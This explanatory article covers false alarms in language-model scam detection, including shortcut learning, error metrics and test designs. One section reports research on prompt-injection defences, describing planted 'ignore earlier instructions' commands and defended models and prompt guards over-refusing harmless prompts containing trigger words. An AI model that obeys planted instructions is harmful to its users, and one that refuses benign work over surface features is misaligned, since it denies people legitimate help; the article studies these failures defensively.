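# False positives in scam detection by language models: legitimate messages that look like scams

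## What is a legitimate message that looks like a scam, and how do classifiers judge it?

Scam detection means deciding whether a text message, email or chat comes from someone trying to defraud the recipient. Phone companies and email providers automated this long ago, and developers now often build detectors on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These detectors are classifiers, which means they label each message "scam" or "legitimate". A message is legitimate if its sender is who they claim to be and intends no fraud, so unwanted marketing counts as legitimate. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a classifier labels a legitimate message a scam.

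Consider two text messages, both inventions, to customers of an imaginary Marlow Bank. The bank's fraud team sends this one:

> Marlow Bank: We have stopped a payment of £412.60 to Halden Electronics and paused your card. If this was not you, tap the link below or call us now. Your card will stay paused until we hear from you.

A fraudster sends this one:

> Marlow Bank: We have stopped a payment of £389.99 to Halden Electronics and paused your card. If this was not you, tap the link below or call us now to keep your account safe.

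| | The bank's alert | The fraudster's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account warning | Yes | Yes |
| Urgency | Yes | Yes |
| Link and phone number | Yes | Yes |
| Request to act | Yes | Yes |
| Sender | The bank | A stranger using the bank's name |
| Where the link leads | The bank's own site | A copy of its login page |
| Use of the reply | The bank releases or cancels the card | The fraudster logs in and moves the money |

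The two texts are alike in surface form, meaning the template, wording, tone, layout and typical elements of a message, as distinct from its sender's intent. Their wording is nearly the same. The web address behind the link would differ, but only someone who already knew the bank's real address could use it to tell the texts apart. AARP's *Is That a Real Fraud Alert from Your Bank or a Scam?* therefore advises people to avoid the link and phone number in the message and to reach the bank through a trusted website or the number on their card.

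Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, studied texts that British phone users had reported as suspicious. One example is a delivery scam that tells the recipient they missed a parcel and gives a link for redelivery. According to the paper, it differs from a legitimate notice only in what the link does.

"Surface-format mimicry" is a convenient label for this overlap, though not an established term. It doesn't imply that the honest sender intends the resemblance. A bank that writes to a customer about a stopped payment isn't imitating anyone, and scammers do most of the deliberate copying. A look-alike is a harmless text that has the surface form of a harmful one.

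### Which honest messages are at risk, and why they read as they do

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tests its system on difficult cases using harmless conversations from eight situations that scammers exploit: wrong numbers, recruiters' approaches, bank fraud alerts, relatives asking for help, marketplace haggling, customer support, talk about finance and crypto, and gift card purchases. Legitimate delivery notices, one-time passcodes, account-security emails and marketing messages can also look like scams.

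In most legitimate messages that look like scams, the suspicious feature has an honest purpose. A fraud alert is urgent because money may be about to leave the customer's account. A courier includes a link because the customer has to pick a new delivery slot. Recruiters write to strangers, and a daughter who has lost her phone has to ask her mother for money from a number her mother doesn't recognise. One of the job scams in the British reports reads, in part, "I'd like to introduce you to a employment opportunity here". An honest agency could have sent the same message, apart from the grammar.

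Companies' own practices add to the resemblance. Large organisations use contractors to send their mailings, so the sending address often does not match the name in the message. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a detector that checks an email's claimed sender, documents a genuine Netflix investor alert sent from shareholder.com and a genuine US tax authority newsletter sent from govdelivery.com. Banks once promised customers that they would never ask for a click or a passcode. According to PaymentsJournal's *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake*, which reports a study by the research firm Javelin, scammers have begun to copy what bank staff do, and real bank correspondence looks more and more like fraud.

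The standard warning signs fit many honest messages. In *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on phishing by text message (phishing is the impersonation of a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or money). The red-flag words they collected include "alert", "verify", "blocked", "suspend", "update" and "refund". An honest message about a blocked card or a late refund would naturally include several of these words.

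### How often people make the same mistake

People also mistake genuine messages for scams, in some experiments more often than not. In *Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection*, Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman (2025) showed 187 US smartphone users screenshots of nine real and seven fake text messages in random order. Most of the messages used well-known brands such as Amazon, PayPal and Walmart. Participants first said how likely they were to interact with each message, without knowing the study was about fraud, and in a second round said whether it was real or fake. For the real messages, 32.0% of answers were "real", 41.5% were "fake" and 26.5% were "I don't know". The study's headline accuracy on real messages, 43.6% against 67.1% on fakes, evidently excludes the "I don't know" answers. Familiarity with the brand did not significantly predict accuracy. Participants also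 clicked on the parts of each message that affected how comfortable they felt. Clicking on the sender or the link was associated with better detection of fakes but not with better recognition of real messages.

In a larger experiment, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023, *Can you spot a scam?*) tested the effect of teaching people the warning signs. They recruited 1,000 Kenyans online to judge twelve text messages in two blocks of six. Eight of the messages were scams and four were official messages from banks or phone companies. In the first block, participants classified 74% of the scams and 66% of the genuine messages correctly. Half of them then read an infographic with common advice to beware of typos, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for private information. In the second block, people without the advice classified 69% of scams and 71% of genuine messages correctly. The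 advice barely changed overall accuracy. It raised accuracy on scams by 8 percentage points and lowered accuracy on genuine messages by 7 to 9, depending on whether participants earned money for correct answers.

The lost accuracy came from the two genuine messages, out of four, that contained one of the warning signs. With so few messages, this is only suggestive, but it fits other findings. *Preliminary Results from a U.S. Demographic Analysis of SMiSh Susceptibility* (Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum, 2023) reports a survey of 1,007 US adults in which those with more security training did worse at rating possible scam texts. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024) reports that 76.5% of participants in the same survey wrongly judged the simulated real messages to be fake.

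Email studies give much lower figures. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of legitimate and phishing emails around a fictitious energy company. ChatGPT 5.2 drafted the emails and people edited them. After a short training module, thirty participants judged 146 of the emails. They called 11.2% of the legitimate emails phishing and missed 25.3% of the phishing emails. The researchers also counted how many of six cues each email contained: links, attachments, impersonal greetings, pressure to act fast, senders from outside the company and requests for personal details. Each additional cue in a legitimate email cut the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. Participants did worst on legitimate surveys and prize promotions, judging 77.8% correctly. Links alone seem to matter. In *URL Inspection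 Tasks* (2025), people correctly handled 95% to 98% of legitimate emails without links but 87% to 89% of those with links, even before the researchers' intervention made them warier.

Human error rates in these studies range from 11% to 76%, which is too wide a range to describe a single ability. Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of messages. Kubilay and colleagues picked texts on which their coders had disagreed or felt unsure, whereas Winokur and colleagues excluded messages they found too ambiguous. An email also gives more context than a screenshot of a text. None of these figures measures how often people make mistakes in everyday life, and a classifier's score can be compared with one of them only if both come from the same messages.

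Reports from ordinary phone users are a rougher guide. Of the 530,555 distinct texts in the British data, Agarwal and colleagues classed 36.47% as not fraudulent. Nearly all of these were marketing, and the rest were one-time codes. Many of the reports were surely complaints about nuisance rather than mistakes, and some may have been accidental, since the phone's "delete" button sits beside "delete and report". But some people stop trying to tell the difference. A student in *International Students and Scams* (2025) described reporting every message as junk and "losing the authentic messages" as a result.

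### The kinds of classifier

Four designs account for most of the research. They differ in what they learn from and in what information they can use.

A *fine-tuned text classifier* is an existing language model that developers have trained further on messages people labelled "scam" or "legitimate", so that it gives each new message a score. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which covers Korean phone scams, fine-tuned several models, the best of which had 10.8 billion parameters. It reports an average false-positive figure of 0.02 after fine-tuning, against 0.24 for general commercial models. Fine-tuning can evidently help a great deal on the material it is designed for, but whether the gain carries over to other legitimate messages depends on which ones were in the training set.

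*Zero-shot classification* uses no labelled examples. A person asks a general model whether a message is a scam, and the answer is the label. If the application needs a score, it can ask the model for a number or use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". Members of the public use zero-shot classification when they paste a strange text into a chatbot. Northeastern University's *Can AI help you identify a scam?* describes a test of this use by the computer scientist Jessica Staddon. She tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 300 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 192 of them labelled as scams. In early results, the models did better when the prompt named no company.

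A *pipeline* splits the work into several model calls and adds lookups. For the Marlow Bank texts, one call might extract the claimed sender and the requested action, a database might supply the bank's real web addresses, and a last step would compare those addresses with the link. *PiMRef* works roughly this way for email. It raises an alarm only when the sender's address doesn't match the claimed identity and the email also asks the recipient to do something. A pipeline can use facts that aren't in the message, which the other designs usually cannot.

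A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. If *h* is the list for one message, the probe's score is *w · h + b*, a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Probes take little compute to run. They also show whether the activations contain information that separates scams from honest messages, even where the model's written answer is wrong.

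### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are scams.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

A classifier that flags 45 of 900 legitimate messages and 90 of 100 scams has a *false-positive rate* (the share of legitimate messages flagged) of 5% and a *recall* (the share of scams flagged) of 90%. Its *precision* (the share of flagged messages that are scams) is 90 of 135, or 67%. So a third of the flagged messages are legitimate even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, and that share grows as scams become rarer.

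Most classifiers produce a score and flag messages that score above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms in this example from 45 to 18 and the detected scams from 90 to 75. The false-positive rate would fall to 2%, precision would rise to 81% and recall would drop to 75%, though the classifier would still rank messages in the same order. The advice in the Kenyan experiment affected people much as lowering a threshold would affect a classifier, raising their recall from 69% to about 77% and their false-positive rate from 29% to between 36% and 38%.

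*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen scam higher than a randomly chosen legitimate message, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the classifier ranks messages but does not determine the false-positive rate. Winokur and colleagues trained logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on the text of their emails, on the six cues, and on both together. The cue-only version had a slightly higher AUROC than the text-only version, 0.894 against 0.869. But the text-only version had a precision of 90% and a recall of 55%, against 82% and 71% for the cue-only version. Those averages imply that the text-only version flagged roughly one legitimate email in twenty and the cue-only version about one in seven.

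AUROC also depends on which legitimate messages are in the test. If most of them are chats between friends, a classifier can have an AUROC close to 1 and still give Marlow Bank's genuine alert the same score as the fraudster's copy.

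## Why does a classifier learn the form of a scam and not its intent?

A developer trains a scam classifier on messages that people have labelled. The labels depend on what each sender intended, but the classifier receives only the text. It gives each message a probability of being a scam. A formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. Any feature that is more common in one class than in the other helps to reduce the loss, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

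A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means is a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, give a condition under which classifiers learn shortcuts. Let *x* be a text, *z* its label and *φ(x)* a surface feature, such as the presence of a certain word. The danger arises when, in the training data,

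*I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)*

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surface feature carries far more information about the label than intent does, the classifier can reach a low loss by flagging every text that has the feature, including harmless ones.

The condition can't literally hold in a correctly labelled dataset, because the label records the intent, and no surface feature can carry more information about the label than the intent does. The condition makes sense if the right-hand side counts only what the classifier can work out about intent from the text. A classifier can easily detect a link, but it needs some knowledge of how banks and thieves operate to work out that a request for a passcode serves a theft. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in network traffic classification, describes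 earlier detection methods that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of scams and legitimate messages, and urgent wording with a link appears in 80% of the scams and 2% of the legitimate messages. The combination is 40 times as common in the scams (80 / 2), so its *likelihood ratio* is 40.

A classifier that used nothing else would correctly label 80% of the scams and 98% of the legitimate messages, or 89% overall. The usual loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It would be 0.69 for a classifier that always answered "50%" and 0.32 for one that made the best use of this feature. So one easy feature removes more than half the loss, and training can reduce only the remainder by learning anything subtler.

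The odds of a scam after seeing the feature are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With balanced classes, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 40 to 1, so the classifier's estimated probability of a scam is 97.6%.

Now suppose the classifier goes to work on messages from banks, or from people who claim to be banks. Of the genuine alerts, 60% combine urgency with a link, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 60, or 1.33. If 1% of the messages are scams, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the right answer is about 1.3%. The reported 97.6% combines two mistakes, one about how common the feature is among legitimate messages and one about how common scams are:

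| | Half of messages are scams | 1% of messages are scams |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio 40 (training set) | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Likelihood ratio 1.33 (bank alerts) | 57.1% | 1.3% |

A developer who corrects only for the rarity of scams still gets 28.8%, more than twenty times the right figure.

These numbers are made up, but real datasets can be more lopsided. *Machine Learning Driven Smishing Detection Framework for Mobile Security* (2024) reports that links appear in 25.13% of the scam texts in its dataset and 0.27% of the legitimate ones, which gives a link alone a likelihood ratio of about 93.

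### Where the imbalance comes from

Classifiers learn the form of a scam partly because scammers reuse their wording. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes a system that collects job-scam messages and replies to the senders. Between April 2025 and January 2026 it gathered 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers. After removing common words, personal names and brands, the researchers counted identical opening messages. The most common, in which a recruiter claims to be impressed with the recipient's profile and offers a flexible remote role, occurred 600 times. The next four occurred 318, 220, 151 and 103 times. Scammers also reused sentences later in the conversations. One confirming the victim's "training code" appeared in 113 conversations, and another offering a $10 bonus for registering appeared in 88. A classifier trained on messages this repetitive can label many of them correctly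 from the wording alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else.

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, however, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that rigid templates made up less than 5% of 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Romance and wrong-number scams vary with the victim's replies, but fake delivery notices had an average similarity of 96%, on a measure that compares numerical representations of the texts. Repetition is therefore strongest in the kinds of scam that resemble routine messages from couriers, toll agencies and recruiters. In other scams, a classifier's shortcut would have to come from shared vocabulary, which can be enough. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on 3,201 artificial chats, and models that used word frequencies beat models that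 used only features designed by the researchers.

The other part of the imbalance comes from the legitimate messages, or negatives. Researchers can't easily collect genuine bank alerts, which are private, so they use what is available. The 2024 dataset with the ratio of 93 draws on the SMS Spam Collection, a widely used source. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, 3,375 of the collection's legitimate texts came from volunteers in Singapore, mostly students. Texts between friends rarely include warnings about blocked accounts.

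For email, the legitimate examples usually come from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) puts the archive at 517,401 messages and calls it a common source of harmless email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) notes that most widely used email datasets date from before 2010. Recent tests of language models still use them. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 20 legitimate emails, all from Enron.

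Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on a mixture of three email datasets, one of which included Enron messages, and published the weights in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*. These weights show what the classifier learned from the emails. A positive weight pushes the score towards phishing and a negative one towards legitimate.

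| Counts towards phishing | Weight | Counts towards legitimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| http | 7.12 | enron | −5.42 |
| remove | 5.89 | vince | −4.87 |
| click | 4.21 | houston | −3.41 |
| free | 2.89 | meeting | −3.12 |

The classifier's strongest signs of a legitimate email are the name of a defunct company and the first name of someone who appears in that company's email. Its strongest sign of phishing is a fragment of a web address, although the researchers had tried to remove web addresses before training. When they tested it on an ordinary sale announcement, with 50% off and a link to the new collection, it assigned a 90% probability of phishing.

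A classifier's weights show what it uses, but not how it would behave with different training data. The closest thing to an experiment on real text messages is *Detecting SMS Spam in the Age of Legitimate Bulk Messaging* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained a support vector machine, a statistical classifier much simpler than a language model, on 747 spam texts and 55,835 personal ones. Its precision was 94.1% on similar texts. They then tested it on texts from public websites that display whatever arrives at a shared phone number, mostly login codes and requests to verify an account. It flagged about 8% of the legitimate messages, and its precision fell to 23.8%.

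One false alarm was a genuine WhatsApp text with a login code and a verification link. The classifier had learned large positive weights for numbers and links. The words "code" and "verify" might have counted in the message's favour, but their weights were 0.046 and 0.000 because the words hardly appeared in the personal texts used for training. The researchers then added labelled messages from the websites to the training set and retrained the classifier by the same method. The weights fell to −0.402 for "code" and −0.706 for "verify", a change that must have come from the new messages. However, the study was about unwanted advertising, not fraud.

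Keywords are also enough to separate scam calls from genuine ones in some datasets. In *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted the 50 most informative terms from four sets of call transcripts. Using only these terms, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of at least 0.99 on every set. The researchers then had Claude 3.5 write new scam and genuine calls that all contained the 50 terms, and accuracy fell to 0.53, about chance. Most of the errors were missed scams, since recall was only 0.16. If the two classes were equal in size, which fits the reported figures, the classifier flagged about 10% of the genuine calls. The original score therefore depended on vocabulary, but the experiment doesn't show that scam words alone trigger false alarms, because a classifier that flagged any call containing them would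 have flagged nearly everything.

Fine-tuned language models also make this mistake. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a genuine security alert that its model labelled phishing with a confidence of 0.59. An analysis of which words influenced the label pointed to the urgent wording and the account warning, which outweighed the alert's advice to use the official app. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Mistral Fraud, a model fine-tuned on artificial fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of a set of harmless conversations, although these were small talk with little of a scam's usual form. The model may have learned to flag conversation itself, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

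A classifier that depends on one collection of messages also performs poorly on another. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort texts into "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". It correctly classified 59% of the test messages from the same collection as its training data, but only 39% of 59,991 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no fine-tuning, scored 61% on the researchers' collection and 60% on the company's. This result is consistent with BERT having learned shortcuts, but differences in how the two collections were labelled could also have contributed to its lower score.

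### Experiments on prompt-injection defences

The best-controlled evidence comes from research on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a command on a web page to ignore earlier instructions. Developers either fine-tune the language model to disregard planted instructions or put a separate classifier, called a prompt guard, in front of it. Li and colleagues tested both defences on harmless texts, varying one surface feature at a time.

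For the first kind, the researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral, two openly available models, before and after fine-tuning with two defence methods, StruQ and SecAlign. In the training data, planted instructions tend to come late in the text. To test whether the models had learned to reject any late text, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. They counted every response without an extractable answer as a refusal, so the figures include garbled and missing answers as well as open refusals.

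On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Mistral without a defence failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%, and with SecAlign they were 1.1% and 89.6%. For Llama 3 with StruQ they were 6.0% and 90.0%, but that result is harder to interpret because the Llama prompts, unlike the Mistral prompts, put the second question in a separate field for outside data. StruQ trains a model to give that field less authority, so some of the refusals may be what the developers wanted.

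Li and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the undefended models received the questions one at a time or in pairs. Another test avoids this problem by giving Mistral five questions at once, with and without StruQ. The undefended model kept answering throughout, but the defended model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onward.

The trigger-word test is closer to scam detection, because the models and guards had to label each text as an attack or not. Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Llama 3 flagged 7.1% of them before defence training, 12.4% after StruQ and 15.9% after SecAlign. Mistral flagged 2.7% before defence training, 15.0% after StruQ and none after SecAlign. Defence training raised the rate modestly in three of the four cases. Mistral with StruQ also flagged 11.0% of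 ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can explain little of its 15.0% rate.

The prompt guards made far more errors:

| Prompt guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
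| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words do cause false alarms. When Li and colleagues deleted them from the test prompts, the false refusal rate fell by 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2 and by 8 to 11 points for LakeraGuard, PromptGuard2 and FMOPS (last column). For Deepset, the difference was one prompt. Li and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 points. Each test prompt contained three trigger words, and the rate rose by 40 to 50 points only for ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard. That rise also comes from comparing different prompts, which may differ in subject, so the deletion test gives a fairer estimate. It shows that most of LakeraGuard's excess has some other source. As a control, the researchers also inserted random technical terms of similar length and grammatical role.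 They report that these did not raise the rate, but they give no figures.

The paper describes a third shortcut, a failure on unfamiliar topics, but the evidence for it is thin. That evidence is a loss of accuracy on exam questions after defence training. Three of the four averages reported for the defended models are within a tenth of a point of the averages from the test with two questions per prompt, so the position of the questions could account for much of the loss.

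*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up, supports the main finding. Llama 3 refused none of 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings" before defence training, but it refused 70.5% after StruQ and 24.6% after SecAlign. Meta SecAlign, a later version that Meta trained on Llama 3.1, refused 0.2%. That figure must come from a different or larger set of texts, because one refusal in 61 would be 1.6%. Even so, it suggests that defence training need not produce the shortcut.

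Li and colleagues blame shortcut learning on three conditions that are also present in scam detection. The training labels are binary, the attacks follow narrow patterns, and the data lack matched negatives, which are harmless examples that share an attack's incidental features without the harmful part. Given their experiments, a scam classifier fine-tuned on such data will probably learn shortcuts too. The experiments can't show how often it will flag a bank alert, because even the five guards differ so widely.

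A prompt injection has to contain an instruction to the model, so a careful reader can usually find the harmful part in the text. But the harmful part of a scam may lie outside the text, so a classifier that avoided every shortcut might still be unable to tell Marlow Bank's alert from the fraudster's copy.

### Models that never trained on a scam dataset

None of this directly explains why zero-shot models raise false alarms. They probably depend less on the vocabulary of any one dataset. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, five of them, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, kept a precision above 0.95 on artificial calls. But their false alarm rates vary widely. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini labelled 351 of 1,426 non-scam messages as scams, while another commercial model mislabelled 38. Three explanations for the false alarms are plausible.

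One reason is that models have absorbed the many standard lists of warning signs that banks, police forces and consumer groups publish. Some researchers also put a list in the prompt. The prompt in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists five signs for judging an email: urgent tone, suspicious links, requests for sensitive information, irregular style and lack of professional structure. Three of these describe how the email reads.

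If such lists caused the false alarms, adding one to the prompt ought to produce more of them. Topcuoglu and colleagues tried this with nine older models and a list of twelve signs, including urgency, unsolicited contact and "official-looking communications". For six of the nine, the share of clean texts that the model recognised as clean went up. It rose from 43% to 70% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11% to 57% for GPT-4 Turbo, but fell for GPT-4o, o1 and Mixtral. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, though the prompt with the list also differed in its other wording. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B also answered "uncertain" less often with the list, which may account for part of their gain. The models may also have already been applying a list of their own.

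Another possible cause is the wording of the prompt. Lu and colleagues asked their models, "Does this text look like a scam or not?" The genuine alert from Marlow Bank does look like a scam, so "yes" is the correct answer if the question is taken literally. The researchers used no other wording, and their harmless texts were small talk, so their experiment can't test this explanation.

A general habit of saying "yes" is a poor explanation for false alarms, although it could matter for a particular model. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models classification questions in neutral, yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree forms. In English the models leaned towards "no", whereas people tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".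 This research on leading questions is only partly relevant, because neither study addresses whether models answer differently when asked if a message "looks like a scam" or "is a scam".

Safety training might also make models overcautious about scams, since it makes them refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that three small models refused more than 20% of requests that only sounded toxic after being fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 refusals of toxic requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to harmless phrases in the harmful training examples, the same mechanism that Li and colleagues propose. But both papers measured refusals to answer, and a model that refuses too readily does not necessarily label messages as scams too readily. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams in the test by Lu and colleagues, which is hard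 to reconcile with a general bias towards labelling messages as scams.

When Llama 3 with no defence training was asked whether a text was a prompt injection, it flagged 2.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 7.1% of harmless prompts that contained trigger words. This suggests that a model can respond to form even without training on a lopsided dataset for the task. However, the two sets contained different prompts, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the model's general training was responsible.

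### Form is still evidence

A classifier should still use form, because fraudsters need their victims to click, reply or pay, and have good reason to hurry them. Lu and colleagues report that fake delivery and toll notices were among the scams that language models classified most reliably, and attribute this to the rigid templates. In the NEST-Phish experiment with office emails, each extra warning cue also made phishing easier for people to recognise, though it made legitimate emails harder to recognise.

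The proportions from the worked example show both the benefit and the cost. Take 10,000 messages, made up of 100 scams, 500 genuine bank alerts and 9,400 chats between friends:

| | Messages | With urgency and a link |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 80 |
| Bank alerts | 500 | 300 |
| Chats | 9,400 | 188 |

Of the 568 messages with the feature, 80 are scams. Seeing the feature raises the probability of a scam from 1% to 14%, so a classifier that ignored it would lose useful information. But a classifier that flagged every message with the feature would have a false-positive rate of 4.9% overall, 2% for chats and 60% for bank alerts.

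## How can a test show that a classifier is reacting to form?

Developers usually test a classifier on messages they set aside at random before training. These messages come from the same collection as the training messages, so they contain the same shortcuts. The classifier in the worked example, which used only urgent wording with a link, would score 89% on such a test, but that score would not show that it flags 60% of genuine bank alerts. With a few more such shortcuts, the classifier could score close to 100%.

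*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier trained on prompts built from shared templates. It reached 100.0% accuracy in every run when tested on a random tenth of the prompts. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training and supplied most of the test attacks. This second test covered unfamiliar attacks rather than harmless look-alikes, but the drop suggests that the perfect score mostly reflected familiarity with the templates. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports accuracy of 99.9% to 100% for three phishing classifiers on 3,000 test samples, and adds that results this clean "should raise eyebrows".

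Easy legitimate messages can also make a classifier look better than it is. In the benchmark of *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), for instance, 98.4% of the legitimate emails link to the same domain that sent them, whereas real corporate mail is far less consistent. A more informative test removes the correlation between form and label, so that no classifier can do well on form alone.

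### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a legitimate example chosen because it is easy to confuse with a scam. Developers of spam filters were using them by 2002. That October, the mailing-list post *fully-public corpus of mail available* (jm, 2002) announced a collection of 500 spam emails and 600 legitimate ones, or "ham". Of the ham, 350 messages were easy and 250 were hard, meaning they had features such as HTML, coloured text or "spammish-sounding" phrases. The project behind SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, hosts the collection, and its later description lists 2,500 easy messages but still only 250 hard ones.

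That change in the mix affects the score. Suppose a filter flags 20% of the hard ham and 0.5% of the easy ham. The same filter would have a false-positive rate of 8.6% on the original collection and 2.3% on the later one. A single average is therefore not very informative unless the test also reports the rate on hard negatives.

Prompt injection researchers use a similar test set, NotInject, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes as harmless prompts containing the trigger words of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that such a set is useful because a detector can score well on attacks and ordinary text while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

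A high error rate on hard negatives doesn't show why a classifier gets them wrong. Genuine bank alerts differ from chats between friends in length, subject and sender as well as in urgency, so any of these differences could explain the errors. Li and colleagues needed their deletion test for this reason.

### Contrast sets and matched pairs

A contrast set is a group of near-identical examples in which a small change alters the correct label. The simplest version is a matched pair of one scam and one legitimate message. A researcher can also change the form and leave the intent alone, in which case the correct label stays the same. The two changes have opposite effects on a classifier that uses form and one that recognises intent:

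| What the researcher changes | Correct label | Classifier that uses only form | Classifier that recognises intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Changes | Gives the same answer | Changes its answer |
| Form | Stays the same | May change its answer | Gives the same answer |

If the legitimate message and the scam in each pair have exactly the same form, a classifier that uses only form must give them the same label. It gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50% however many pairs the test contains. But a perfect reader would also score 50% on pairs like Marlow Bank's alert and the fraudster's copy, unless the test showed where the link led.

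Most matched pairs are only partly matched. The legitimate and phishing emails in NEST-Phish share a theme, a scenario and a tone, but Winokur and colleagues deliberately varied the warning cues, and they revised pairs whose phishing email was too hard to tell from its partner. The cues ended up unevenly distributed:

| Cue | Legitimate emails (77) | Phishing emails (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 51.9% | 66.7% |
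| Attachment | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Generic greeting | 45.5% | 60.9% |
| Urgent language | 10.4% | 62.3% |
| External sender | 18.2% | 73.9% |
| Request for personal information | 6.5% | 31.9% |

The pairs prevent a classifier from relying on topic, but it can still do well by relying on cues. Logistic regression reached 77.4% accuracy from the six cues alone. A rule that flags every email with at least three cues would do slightly better, at 80.8%, because three or more appear in 49 of the 69 phishing emails and 8 of the 77 legitimate ones. The human participants, who read the whole emails, reached 82.1%.

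A classifier could therefore get a good overall score on NEST-Phish just by counting cues. Its results on the eight legitimate emails with three or more cues would be better evidence of whether it does this, though eight emails are too few for a reliable false positive rate. Comparing its results on legitimate and phishing emails with equal numbers of cues would also help. Some cues involve more than form. The researchers marked requests for personal information especially where they were inappropriate to the context, which is a judgment about intent. They did not test any language models as classifiers.

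### An experiment that varied wording and fraud separately

The most direct test of whether a scam classifier reacts to form or intent comes from Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*. They wrote 20 scenarios about renting a home online, with 15 versions of each, for 300 conversations in total. Each version combines one of five structural conditions, which determine whether there is a fraud and what kind, with one of three styles of wording.

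One condition is legitimate. In each of the others, the contact lacks the authority they claim, is a real agent with no control over this property, makes a claim that the available records don't support, or sends the renter to an unauthorised payment channel. The wording is overtly risky, neutral or professionally reassuring.

In one scenario, a leasing agent named Maya Chen asks a renter to upload documents and pay an application fee for a studio flat. The overt version says the review batch closes this afternoon and the renter must finish today. The neutral version gives ordinary instructions, and the reassuring version mentions the leasing dashboard. All three versions appear with the genuine agent and with each type of fraud. The models also receive public records showing who manages the flat and which company processes the fees, so a careful reader has evidence of the fraud that doesn't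 depend on tone.

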